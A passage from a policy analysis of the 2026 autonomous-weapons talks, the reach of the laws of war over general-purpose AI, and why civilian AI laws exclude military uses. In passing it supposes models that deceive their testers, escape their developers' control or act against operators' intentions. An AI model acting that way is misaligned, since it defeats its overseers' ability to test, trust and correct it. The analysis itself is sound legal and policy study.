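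Non-governmental organisations, including the campaign Stop Killer Robots, called the mandate disappointing and the lowest common denominator. Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's director, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told reporters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to the Cyprus Mail.

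The diplomat's verdict seems about right. The 2023 mandate called for "a set of elements of an instrument", and the new one calls for the instrument itself, with a recommendation on its legal form by a fixed date. That is progress, but it took three years and is very little compared with the campaign's original aim. In 2013 the coalition wanted a ban before anyone had built these weapons. By the time the experts report in 2028, armies will probably have had several more years to build and use them.

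### How the consensus rule produces this result

Suppose a hundred governments want to negotiate and one doesn't. If the week ends without agreement, the expert group has no mandate and the hundred lose the forum they have worked in for years. The objector loses little, because it didn't want new rules. The hundred therefore have more reason to give way, and each concession brings the next draft a little closer to what the objector would accept.

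But Russia has something to lose if the CCW talks collapse. In September its delegate called discussing these weapons in other forums "counterproductive", presumably because Russia has no veto in most of them. Russia therefore had a reason to offer the majority just enough to keep them in Geneva. The campaign had similarly read the 2023 mandate as an attempt to keep the work from moving to the General Assembly. Nobody outside the Russian delegation can confirm the motive, but both mandates are consistent with it.

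Consensus also hides how many governments oppose a proposal. Once Russia had objected, others with the same doubts could keep quiet. One diplomat told AFP that "only one delegation" was actively opposing negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. The United States had also opposed a mandate for binding rules.

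Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement". Article 8 of the convention provides a way around this. Any party can propose a protocol, and if a majority of parties agree, the Secretary-General must call a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the number needed at 65, and 70 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate, but they had not said they would do so over the objections of Russia and the United States. Opponents could also come to the conference and demand consensus again, because Article 8 sets no voting rule for it and requires the "full participation" of the states there.

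### What states would gain and lose by leaving

An Ottawa-style process would take place outside the UN among states that already want a ban, as the landmine negotiations did. Those states could vote, set a deadline, restore what the experts cut, and add a ban on weapons that target people. On the Saturday before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare such a "parallel process", because she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted legal limits in the CCW.

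A treaty made outside the CCW would lack most of the major military powers. Without the United States, Russia and Israel, it would leave many of the weapons unregulated, and some likely members might hesitate to give up a weapon that a hostile neighbour keeps. Britain, which called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject in September, might stay out too. The landmine treaty still changed how some non-members behaved, but mines had become embarrassing to own, unlike autonomous drones.

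The General Assembly falls between the two. It could open negotiations by majority vote, invite every UN member and use the UN's staff and buildings. The treaty would carry more authority than one negotiated by a self-selected group of states. States that disliked the treaty could still attend and influence the text, but they could also slow the negotiations, especially if the Assembly chose to negotiate by consensus.

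That happened with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final negotiating conference. Supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, but China joined in 2020. China's decision to join is encouraging for campaigners, since it also abstained on autonomous weapons in October 2026. But Russia has never joined the treaty, and the United States signed but did not ratify it.

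Campaigners have talked about leaving since at least 2021, but governments have so far preferred the forum that includes the major powers. Calls to leave came again after the latest conference. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people will now have to pursue legal rules "elsewhere", and the ICRC urged governments to "find a way" to act on the First Committee's vote. On 24 November Anews described the General Assembly as a possible alternative but did not report that any government had begun to use it. The October resolution goes next to the full Assembly, which usually votes on its committees' disarmament texts in December.

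## Can the laws of war reach the development of general-purpose AI?

How much any treaty on autonomous weapons affects frontier AI will depend partly on the scope of international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL applies in peacetime and to arms production, but only where there is a weapon, and a company that trains a general-purpose model usually hasn't made a weapon.

### Where a frontier model drops out

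IHL applies in armed conflicts between states or involving organised armed groups. If police in a peaceful country fly an armed drone over a demonstration, human rights law applies instead and permits force only when absolutely necessary. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons built to attack people could end up in police hands, where their use would probably break that law.

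Some duties under IHL apply in peacetime. States must teach their soldiers the rules, make serious violations crimes under domestic law, and check new weapons before using them. So a company's training a model in peacetime doesn't by itself put that model beyond the reach of IHL.

The bigger obstacle is whom the law binds. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS states that IHL imposes obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". That list omits companies, though it covers the people who run them as individuals. A court can convict an executive who knowingly helps an army commit war crimes, but IHL has no rules for how a software firm should run its ordinary business.

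IHL is also limited to "means and methods of warfare". Means are weapons and the systems for using them, and methods are ways of fighting, such as starving a city. A newly trained model that writes letters and computer programs is neither. Armies also depend on trucks, steel and weather forecasts, and the laws of war have never regulated their production.

A general model comes closest to being a weapon by itself in cyber operations, because many lawyers count software that damages an enemy's systems as a means of warfare. An army that acquired a model to attack a power grid would probably have to treat it as a means of warfare. But a bank using the same model to find holes in its own defences would not be using a weapon.

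### What Article 36 requires

The duty to check new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A weapon that another army has used for years still counts as new to a state buying it for the first time.

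The word "study" means that a review can begin while a weapon exists only on paper. If a defence ministry pays a contractor to find out whether a language model could choose targets, the ministry is studying a weapon. Company researchers investigating how language models learn are not studying a weapon, even if an arms maker later uses their results.

About 175 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, China and Britain. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not. The United States still reviews its weapons under its own military policy. Some lawyers argue that every state must review its weapons, because a state can't obey the bans on certain weapons without checking what it buys.

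Türkiye rejected that view on the last day of the experts' September session. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, its delegate said that the text's "must" provisions, including the one on legal reviews, bound each state only to the extent of its existing obligations, and that Türkiye did not accept them as settled customary law. She also said that nothing in the report should affect states' legitimate research, development and industrial activities. The December draft had said only that states "should" conduct reviews. The change to "must" was a gain for supporters of a treaty, but on Türkiye's reading it does not change Türkiye's obligations.

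Article 36 has other weaknesses. States need not disclose their reviews, and few are known to have a regular procedure. The reviews also consider only whether a weapon's use would be lawful. A weapon that reliably attacked tanks could be lawful even if it contained a model that might deceive its testers or explain to an amateur how to grow a pathogen.

The ICRC wanted the experts' text to require states to test autonomous weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments" and ensure that the weapons identify and select targets predictably. These requirements somewhat resemble the mandatory tests proposed for frontier models. But the ICRC's tests would measure how well a weapon performs its one task, whereas tests of a frontier model are meant to find dangerous abilities that its developer may never have intended.

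### The expert group's definition

The CCW is narrower in scope than IHL as a whole. Its full title refers to restrictions on the *use* of certain conventional weapons, and it applies to armed conflicts. The United Nations' *Provisional agenda* for the 2026 sessions set out the experts' mandate, which covered "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems" and included considering the existing protocols as examples.

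Those protocols mostly don't restrict development. Protocol IV, the campaigners' favourite precedent, bans states from using or transferring blinding lasers, but not from making them. Natalie Nunn argues in a Lieber Institute article that an early and precise ban can still change what engineers build. That is plausible, since few armies will pay for a weapon they can't use. However, the United States had cancelled its laser programme before states adopted the protocol.

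The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons combined with other technology into a system that can find, choose and attack a target on its own. This description, like the ICRC's definition, doesn't mention AI. Other provisions address some problems typical of AI, such as software that learns during a mission and bias in data sets, but they apply only to systems that are already autonomous weapons.

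A general model can't engage a target until somebody connects it to a weapon, and in the December draft a weapon is an essential part of the combination. The draft therefore doesn't seem to cover the model alone, even though the group's chair emphasized in September what a system can do, and someone could show a model photographs and ask which vehicles to attack.

States can widen or narrow this kind of wording by agreement. In 2025 they argued about the word "lethal". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, New Zealand, Brazil, Switzerland and others said it was unnecessary because IHL doesn't sort weapons by whether they kill. The chair kept the word but added a paragraph to explain it. Under the December version, a system used only to injure people or damage objects still counts. This widened the definition, but it still covers only weapons.

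### One model, from training to a strike

Suppose a private company in a country at peace trains a large language model, and testers find that it gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. IHL has no rule that the company could break, and the government has no duty under Article 36 to review the model. People who want to stop its release would need another law. The answer would differ if the defence ministry had commissioned the model to choose targets, because the ministry would then be developing a weapon.

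The company then sells the model to the public. Most customers use it for letters and programming, but a rebel commander in a civil war abroad asks it to help plan the shelling of a village. IHL binds the commander, and a court could try him for attacking civilians. The company isn't a party to the war, but its executives might be guilty of complicity if they knew what he was doing and kept serving him.

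The laws of war have been used to prosecute the supplier of an ordinary product. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy, whose firm had supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The prosecution had to prove the two men knew that the SS was using it to kill people. A company with millions of customers seldom knows that much about any of them, and convicting the seller does not restrict the product.

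Next, an army buys access to the model. No review is required while its staff use the model to translate manuals. Then engineers connect it to an armed drone. Image software describes the vehicles below in words, and the language model compares each description with the commander's order to destroy enemy troop transport. If they match, the drone attacks. The drone now fits the expert group's definition, and a state that has joined Additional Protocol I must review it.

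The army can put pressure on the company during procurement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in a note on UNODA's page for the 2026 talks, describes this as the phase when armies carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will work together. The army could demand details of how the company trained the model, or refuse to buy without them, but the company could turn down the contract. If the reviewers find the drone too unpredictable to use lawfully, the army must restrict it or give it up, but the company may go on selling the same model to everyone else and start training a stronger one.

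If the army instead had the model draw up a list of vehicles for an officer to approve, the system would fall outside the definition. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 would still require a review. A new way of choosing targets could count as a method of warfare, but an army could also describe the software as an office tool.

Suppose war breaks out and the drone destroys a bus that carried soldiers that morning but is now carrying families. IHL applies in full. The attacking state is responsible for what its forces do and owes reparation for any violation, and a court might convict the commander if he launched the drone knowing that it would probably hit civilians. The ICRC uses a similar example to argue for a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Earlier drafts contained that rule, but the July 2026 draft did not, and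 the ICRC asked states to restore it.

Suppose also that the drone needs the company's data centre in order to work. IHL allows attacks on a civilian object that makes an effective contribution to military action, if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear how this rule applies to models, training data and computing facilities that civilians and soldiers share. They fear it could expose researchers to attack if an army has reused their work. So IHL might allow the enemy to bomb the data centre, if the attack is proportionate, even though it has no rule about what the company trained there.

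Finally, the company replaces the model with a new version. The experts' December draft asks states to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for a review after model updates but doesn't define a "substantial" update. A careful army would insist on a frozen copy of the model and test any replacement. IHL would still leave the company free to update the public version.

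### Treaties that ban development

The best argument that weapons law could go further comes from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Both forbid their parties to develop these weapons, in peace or in war, and both cover materials that also have civilian uses.

Their solution, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, is to judge a material by what people intend to do with it. The chemical convention treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but a chemical weapon in a barrel bomb, even though it is not on the convention's lists of particularly dangerous chemicals. The biological convention similarly covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities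 that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Since neither ban depends on a fixed list, both also cover substances discovered later.

The chemical convention also covers private companies. Each party must apply the prohibitions to people and firms on its territory through its own criminal law. Plants that make more than a set amount of certain chemicals must report their production, and international inspectors can visit many of them. These chemicals include phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and factories now use to make plastics.

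A treaty on AI could copy all of this. It could prohibit developing any model except for peaceful purposes, and require inspections of large data centres. So weapons law can sometimes reach a private company's work on a technology with civilian uses.

The criterion would allow almost all frontier models, though, because a company that trains a model to sell as an assistant has a peaceful purpose. A model's capability also isn't evidence of intent in the way that a suspicious quantity of a chemical is. A barrel of nerve agent in a garage has no innocent explanation, but a very capable model has many. People who want limits on frontier AI worry that a model may be dangerous even when its makers mean well, and a rule about intentions doesn't address that.

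The inspections are a better precedent than the criterion. A factory has to report when its output passes a certain tonnage, and a law on frontier AI could make a company report when a training run uses a certain amount of computing power. But governments accepted inspectors in civilian plants to protect a complete ban on a weapon that most of them were willing to give up. The two-tier approach would leave most autonomous weapons legal, and there is no comparable ban on AI for inspectors to protect. Biological technology is closer to software in how easily people can hide it, and the biological convention has no inspectors.

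The biological convention might also apply to frontier AI directly rather than by analogy. Its Article IV obliges each party to take any necessary measures to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. If a model made such weapons much easier for amateurs to develop, a government could argue that the article requires it to test such models or restrict their release. The article lets each government decide which measures are necessary, so another government could reach the opposite conclusion. It is still a more direct legal reason to limit a general-purpose model than anything in the autonomous weapons texts, and it does not depend on the campaign against killer robots.

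### The duty to ensure respect

Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions in all circumstances. The ICRC reads this as a duty to use whatever influence a state has over other warring parties, as well as over its own army. On that reading, a government should not supply arms that it expects the buyer to use for violations. The same argument could be extended to require governments to stop frontier AI companies based in their countries from equipping armies that break the law. The experts' draft gives this some support, since it says that states must prevent and suppress violations "relating to LAWS by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction".

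The United States disputes that Article 1 creates such a broad duty towards other countries' wars. But even the ICRC's reading requires a connection between the help and the violations. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had encouraged acts contrary to humanitarian law by writing a manual on guerrilla warfare and giving it to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The manual was only text, like a language model's answers, so giving advice can be enough. But the United States wrote it for particular fighters in a particular war.

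When a company trains a model that it will sell to everyone, the training has no such connection to anyone's war crimes. The duty might require a government to block a sale to a particular army, or to make the company cut off a customer, but it gives no reason to halt training. Victims would also find the duty hard to enforce, since it binds states, and international courts generally hear such cases only when the states involved have accepted their jurisdiction.

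The Martens clause, which also appears in the experts' draft, has the same limit, because it protects civilians and combatants where no treaty does.

### A separate class for weapons that use AI

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose treating AI-powered weapons as a separate class. They argue that the usual definition of autonomous weapons groups the Israeli Harpy, a 1980s weapon that homes in on radar and behaves predictably, with systems whose software may fail without warning in conditions unlike those it was trained in. For instance, a model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert.

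A military system would have to meet two criteria to join the new class. It must depend on machine learning to work, in a way that brings risks such as misidentified targets, and the machine learning must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises a person. The second criterion is broader than the expert group's definition because it covers software that recommends targets to an officer. The systems listed in the proposal include Defense Llama, a command tool from the American company Scale AI, and Israel's Lavender. In the worked example, the rules would cover both the drone and the list of vehicles for an officer's approval.

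So the proposal would close a gap, but it has little to do with frontier AI. The simple classifier reportedly used in the Zaporizhzhia drone would meet both criteria, while a newly trained frontier model would meet neither because it belongs to no military system. States could write a narrower class for weapons that contain frontier models, but it would miss most dangerous weapons, and an army could avoid the rules by using a slightly weaker model.

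The proposal also aims to avoid restricting civilian research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that governments which see AI as a military asset will impose secrecy on laboratories and limit researchers' travel, and they want universities and companies to keep military and civilian work apart. They recommend that a voluntary consortium set common standards for checking the weapons and that each government test its own systems. They want two outright bans, on AI that makes nuclear launch decisions and on AI that commands human soldiers, but both concern military use.

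Defining weapons by their technology has drawbacks as well. Nunn warns that if rules depend on labels, "the law will chase engineering semantics". She points to Protocol III, which covers weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. States have argued ever since about munitions that burn people but have another official purpose. Laura Bruun of SIPRI found that past treaties have based prohibitions on a weapon's physical description, its function, its effects or the way armies use it. She thinks prohibitions based on function suit autonomous weapons best, because states worry most about whether people still control the choice of target. This is a good reason to leave AI out of the definition, but a treaty that did so would add no rules for AI as such.

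### Legal necessity and drafting choice

Better drafting of a weapons treaty wouldn't close all of the gap. IHL protects people in armed conflict, so it can't govern dangers that arise without a war, such as an amateur with a pathogen or a model that escapes its developer's control in a data centre. A peaceful product also can't count as a means of warfare just because an army might want it one day, or IHL would have to regulate trucks and steel too.

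Much of the rest depends on what states choose. They could ban both the development and use of some autonomous weapons, as the ICRC proposed in August 2026 for weapons that target people. They could also cover software that recommends targets, require governments to make the rules binding on companies, and create an inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons. A new CCW protocol need not be limited to armed conflict, because a 2001 amendment lets states give it a different scope. Deleting design and development from the experts' final text in September was also a political decision.

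A treaty with all of these additions would bind a company that built or adapted a model for weapons, and might require it to document its training data and accept inspections. But the treaty would not apply to the company's general-purpose model until someone set out to make it part of a weapon. To require tests or a licence before then, governments would need an agreement about AI itself, which they would have to justify by the dangers of the model rather than the conduct of war.

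## Why do civilian AI laws and frontier safety agreements leave out the military?

Weapons law covers so few general-purpose models that limits on frontier AI have to come mainly from civilian rules. Governments have written many such rules in recent years, and most of the important ones exclude military AI. The most direct test of the confinement view is whether any of the drafters cited the Geneva talks as the reason for the exclusion.

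### What the two European texts exclude

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and puts separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems to the extent that people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers both ministries and private contractors.

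The word "exclusively" keeps the clause fairly narrow. A company that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and to a port authority must comply with the Act, though the Act does not restrict the army's use of it. The clause depends on how a system is used, so a translation program designed for tourists also falls outside the Act while soldiers use it on an operation. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems less precisely, as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes.

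Article 2(3) excludes AI *systems*, which the Act distinguishes from models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot. A company that puts a frontier model on the European market must therefore still meet the duties for general-purpose models, even if an army is among its customers. These duties include documenting the model and, for the most powerful models, testing for serious risks. Lawyers could still dispute whether the duties apply to a model sold only to a defence ministry, because the same article protects member states' powers over national security.

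The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states that works on human rights and democracy, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention has three exemptions, according to its official commentary (Council of Europe, 2024). States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still respect international law. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes national defence altogether.

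Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security provision as a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies to private firms as well as public bodies. The research exemption probably matters more to people who want limits on frontier AI, because much of what they fear could happen during training and testing, before anyone outside the company can use the model.

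### Frontier laws and company promises

American state laws on frontier AI deal with the military only indirectly. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A company's work for the Pentagon could therefore fall partly outside the law. New York's legislators revised their RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, along similar lines.

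California's definition comes close to the campaign's concerns where it includes a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight", does something that would be murder if a person did it. The phrase resembles "meaningful human control" from the weapons debate, but lawyers had long asked for meaningful human involvement in automated decisions about credit and jobs, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that legislators borrowed it.

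At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define what level of risk from a model they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The promise depends on how dangerous a model is, so a company that kept its word would have to stop at its own threshold even if the customer were an air force.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also concerns how companies supervise themselves. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed it shortly after several industry leaders called for slower development. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might examine a model that the armed forces also use, but the accord would not limit how they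 use it.

### The "non-military domain" at the United Nations

The clearest exclusions are at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States had drafted. It called for safe and trustworthy AI, but covered only systems "in the non-military domain". A Chinese-led resolution that July, on helping poorer countries to develop AI, had the same limit.

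In August 2025 the Assembly also applied the limit to two new bodies, a scientific panel that assesses evidence about AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments discuss the subject. The panel first met in July 2026, according to Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026).

The panel can still discuss much of frontier AI within this limit. It can study whether a commercial model would help an amateur make a pathogen, because the model is a civilian product. It would probably exceed its mandate if it studied how reliably the same model picks targets for an army. Some cases are harder to classify, such as what happens to civilian safety research when governments start to treat frontier models as military assets.

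### How the exclusions came about

The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 set out options for regulating AI but stated that it did not address military uses, according to the summary in European Sources Online's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act then excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", where their use fell under the EU's common foreign and security policy.

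The AI Act leaves out the military largely for institutional reasons. It regulates products in the EU's single market, where the Commission proposes laws and a majority of governments can pass them. Santopinto (2024), in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, explains that the EU formally has no competence in military AI and that any initiative on autonomous weapons would need unanimous support from member states.

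Governments also wanted the exclusion. According to Santopinto, the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, made sure that the law explicitly left out military AI. Several governments, including France's, also tried to limit the Act's restrictions more generally to preserve Europe's "strategic autonomy", its ability to act without depending on other powers. Santopinto concludes that they were not prepared to give up the military advantages of AI. That motive would have led them to much the same clause even if there had been no talks in Geneva to rely on.

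In late 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council's meetings, circulated a compromise text that also excluded systems for national security. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, reproduces the changes. In the text, Slovenia justified the military exclusion partly by calling public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI used with lethal force. The final law kept that justification, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* shows.

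This reason is the closest the drafting papers come to the confinement view. But the governments referred to a body of law, much of which is older than the campaign, and did not mention negotiations about new rules. They also added the reason after the Commission had already proposed the exclusion on other grounds, so it looks more like a justification than a cause.

The AI Act's national security exclusion has its origins in a dispute over telephone and internet records. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that EU law still applies when governments invoke national security to make private companies help them, for example by storing customers' data. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) recounts how governments responded in 2021 by trying to write a broader exception into a privacy law, one that would also cover private firms. That law stalled, and governments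 put almost the same words into the AI Act. This is why the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", the wording that helps contractors most.

The civil society groups that opposed the clause cared mainly about surveillance. ECNL argued that governments could revive banned systems, such as live facial recognition in public places, by calling them national security tools. It also asked for a narrower military exclusion, because EU treaties do not define "military purposes" and a peacekeeping mission might use face recognition on civilians. But it accepted that the laws of war and human rights law were the right framework for lethal force. Seven other organisations endorsed ECNL's paper, including Access Now and European Digital Rights but not Stop Killer Robots.

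The drafters of the Council of Europe's AI convention took the wording of the defence exemption from the Council's founding Statute of 1949, which puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the organisation's scope. The official commentary lists documents the negotiators took into account, including OECD and UNESCO principles, the EU's AI Act, and the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It lists nothing from the CCW, although talks there on autonomous weapons had been going on for ten years when states adopted the convention.

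American states face a similar limit, because the US Constitution prevents them from regulating the federal government's operations. That probably explains most of what California left out.

The Biden administration may have left military applications out of the UN's AI resolution mainly to make agreement easier. Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) reports that the administration decided to exclude them and that its officials spent months negotiating with other technology powers. Russia and China backed the resolution. Military AI would have been much harder to agree on, and Aguirre gives the same reason for its absence from the OECD's principles.

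### Whether anyone cited the weapons talks

Officials sometimes described military AI as a subject for other forums. After the UN vote in March 2024, a senior American official told reporters that discussions of defence applications were going on in "ample places", including the UN system, according to FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*. The CCW was presumably one of those places, but by 2024 there were others, including a declaration on military AI that Washington had launched. The remark, made after the vote, does not establish that negotiators dropped the subject because other forums were discussing it.

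In his answer to a *Parliamentary question* tabled in 2020, the EU's foreign policy chief, Borrell, called the CCW "the relevant international forum" for autonomous weapons. The Commission was preparing the AI Act at about that time, but Borrell was explaining the EU's weapons policy and did not mention the planned law. The European Parliament also treated the subject as a matter for international agreement. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), it has called for a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons and for international regulation of military AI.

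British preparations for the Bletchley summit provide the most explicit link, although it comes from outside the government. In UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023), the Labour MP Darren Jones predicted that military AI would be off the agenda if China attended. He cited the "standstill at the UN" on autonomous weapons, which Britain had helped to cause, as evidence that there was little hope of global consensus. On his account, the failure of the UN talks discouraged governments from discussing military AI at the summit, whereas on the confinement view governments felt that the talks had taken care of the issue. His article is a forecast, however, and the British organisers may have had other reasons.

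The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction did use the "own forum" argument. It described risks outside the summit's scope as "best addressed by the existing international processes", but did not name the CCW in that passage.

None of these drafting papers or official statements cites the CCW talks as the reason for excluding the military. EU governments negotiated mostly in private, so a diplomat may have made the argument without leaving a public record. But the limits of each institution's powers and governments' wish to avoid restrictions on their armies are enough to explain the exclusions, most of which would probably be the same if nobody had campaigned against autonomous weapons.

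The exclusions also fail to support the confinement view for a more basic reason. Governments regulated or discussed AI in general and left out weapons, rather than treating AI as a weapons problem. The exclusions don't prevent a parliament from adding stricter tests for frontier models, as long as the tests apply to what companies sell to the public.

The campaign's vocabulary did appear in one EU rule from the same period. Borrell reported that the draft rules for the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, denied funding to lethal autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control" over strikes against people. The draft made an exception for early warning systems and countermeasures. The AI Act instead requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, a term the Commission's advisers had already used in their ethics guidelines for civilian AI. The language of the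 weapons debate thus stayed in a rule about weapons, which fits the confinement view, but the same pattern would appear if civilian and military rules came from separate drafting traditions.

In a question submitted in February, members of the European Parliament (2026) noted that the EU had regulated civilian AI according to its ethical values. They asked whether the Commission would use the same values to propose that member states renounce lethal autonomous weapons, or at least regulate them strictly. They treated the civilian law as a precedent for a weapons treaty, the reverse of what Aguirre had hoped for.

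### Where military AI went

Military AI now has its own talks, separate from both the civilian rules and the negotiations on autonomous weapons. Chesterman, reviewing a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes three fields of AI governance (military, conventional and advanced), each discussed largely by its own community of experts. The military community started first, around 2009. Wider debate about conventional civilian AI began around 2016, and serious discussion of advanced models around 2022.

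This order may have confined talks on AI and security to weapons for a time. For nearly ten years the CCW was the main place where diplomats discussed AI and security, and they discussed it as a question about weapons. SIPRI writes in its yearbook account of 2023 that the CCW's "monopoly" on diplomatic talks on AI ended that year. The Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, and Britain hosted the Bletchley summit in November. But judging by the timing, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had more to do with the change than anything that happened in Geneva. Few governments were asking for talks on general-purpose models before then, so it is hard to say that the weapons talks were keeping the subject out.

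The first new forum for military AI was REAIM, a series of summits on "Responsible AI in the Military Domain" that began in The Hague in February 2023 and produces non-binding documents. It covers far more than weapons, including software that sorts intelligence or recommends targets, so its scope includes uses of frontier models that a treaty on autonomous weapons might miss.

Support for the summit declarations on military AI has fallen. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China endorsed the first declaration but not the second, which more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed in Seoul in 2024. Organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, according to SIPRI. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the document at that summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, and the United States, China, Russia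 and Israel did not sign. The document built on proposals that people should remain responsible for military AI from design to use and that AI should never be able to authorise a nuclear strike.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's delegation spoke there in favour of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", so declining to sign did not mean rejecting the whole idea. Still, a voluntary document that the leading military powers won't sign is unlikely to restrain them.

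The UN General Assembly took up military AI only in 2024, after it had adopted resolutions on peaceful uses, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. It now handles AI in three separate series of resolutions. One presses for a treaty on autonomous weapons, another covers non-military AI and created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and the third covers the rest of military AI.

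The first resolution in that third series, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, but only to "matters governed by" international law. It therefore doesn't extend the laws of war to anything they didn't already cover, even if the life cycle includes training a model.

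A second resolution passed in 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The resolution provided for informal exchanges in Geneva. South Korea, its sponsor, expected these to take place in 2026 as part of a "step by step process", according to a United Nations transcript. This process is much newer and much more modest than the weapons talks, yet several of the same governments have opposed it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that Washington and Moscow also opposed a companion resolution on AI in nuclear command.

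### One model before and after a ministry buys it

Suppose a French company trains a frontier model and sells access to it across Europe. The table shows how the rules change depending on which customer uses the model.

| What happens | Under the EU's AI Act | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases the model | Duties for general-purpose models apply | Its own risk thresholds, if it made the Seoul promise |
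| A recruitment firm builds a tool on it to rank job applicants | High-risk duties will apply to the tool from late 2027 | Discrimination and data protection law |
| The defence ministry uses it to sort intelligence reports | The ministry's system is excluded, but the company's duties for the model continue | The laws of war, if the reports guide attacks |
| The ministry lends its system to border police | The Act applies to the police's use | Human rights law |
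| The company trains a separate model for the ministry alone | Probably excluded | The contract, and a weapons review if the model becomes part of a weapon |

The company still has its duties when the ministry starts using the model, because it is still selling the same model to everyone else. The ministry therefore gets a product that the company had to document and test for the civilian market. In the Verfassungsblog analysis, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou doubts that many suppliers will find it profitable to build security-only versions just to avoid the Act. If she is right, civilian law will indirectly improve some of the AI that armies use, despite the exclusion.

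The loan to the border police brings the system back under the Act because policing a border in peacetime is not a military purpose. The police would have to make sure that the system complied. CMS, a law firm, gives border management as an example of a use that may bring a defence system under the Act. A ministry may prefer to buy a compliant system, since it can't always know who will want to borrow it.

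A separate model built for the military is the hardest case. An army might want a model trained on secret data, or one without the safeguards that make commercial models refuse to discuss weapons. Such a model could be as capable as any on the market, and just as dangerous if it were stolen or acted against its operators' intentions. Civilian law probably wouldn't require any testing, so unless the model became part of a weapon, any limits would depend on the defense ministry and the terms the company was willing to accept.

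## Did military use of frontier models bring the two issues together?

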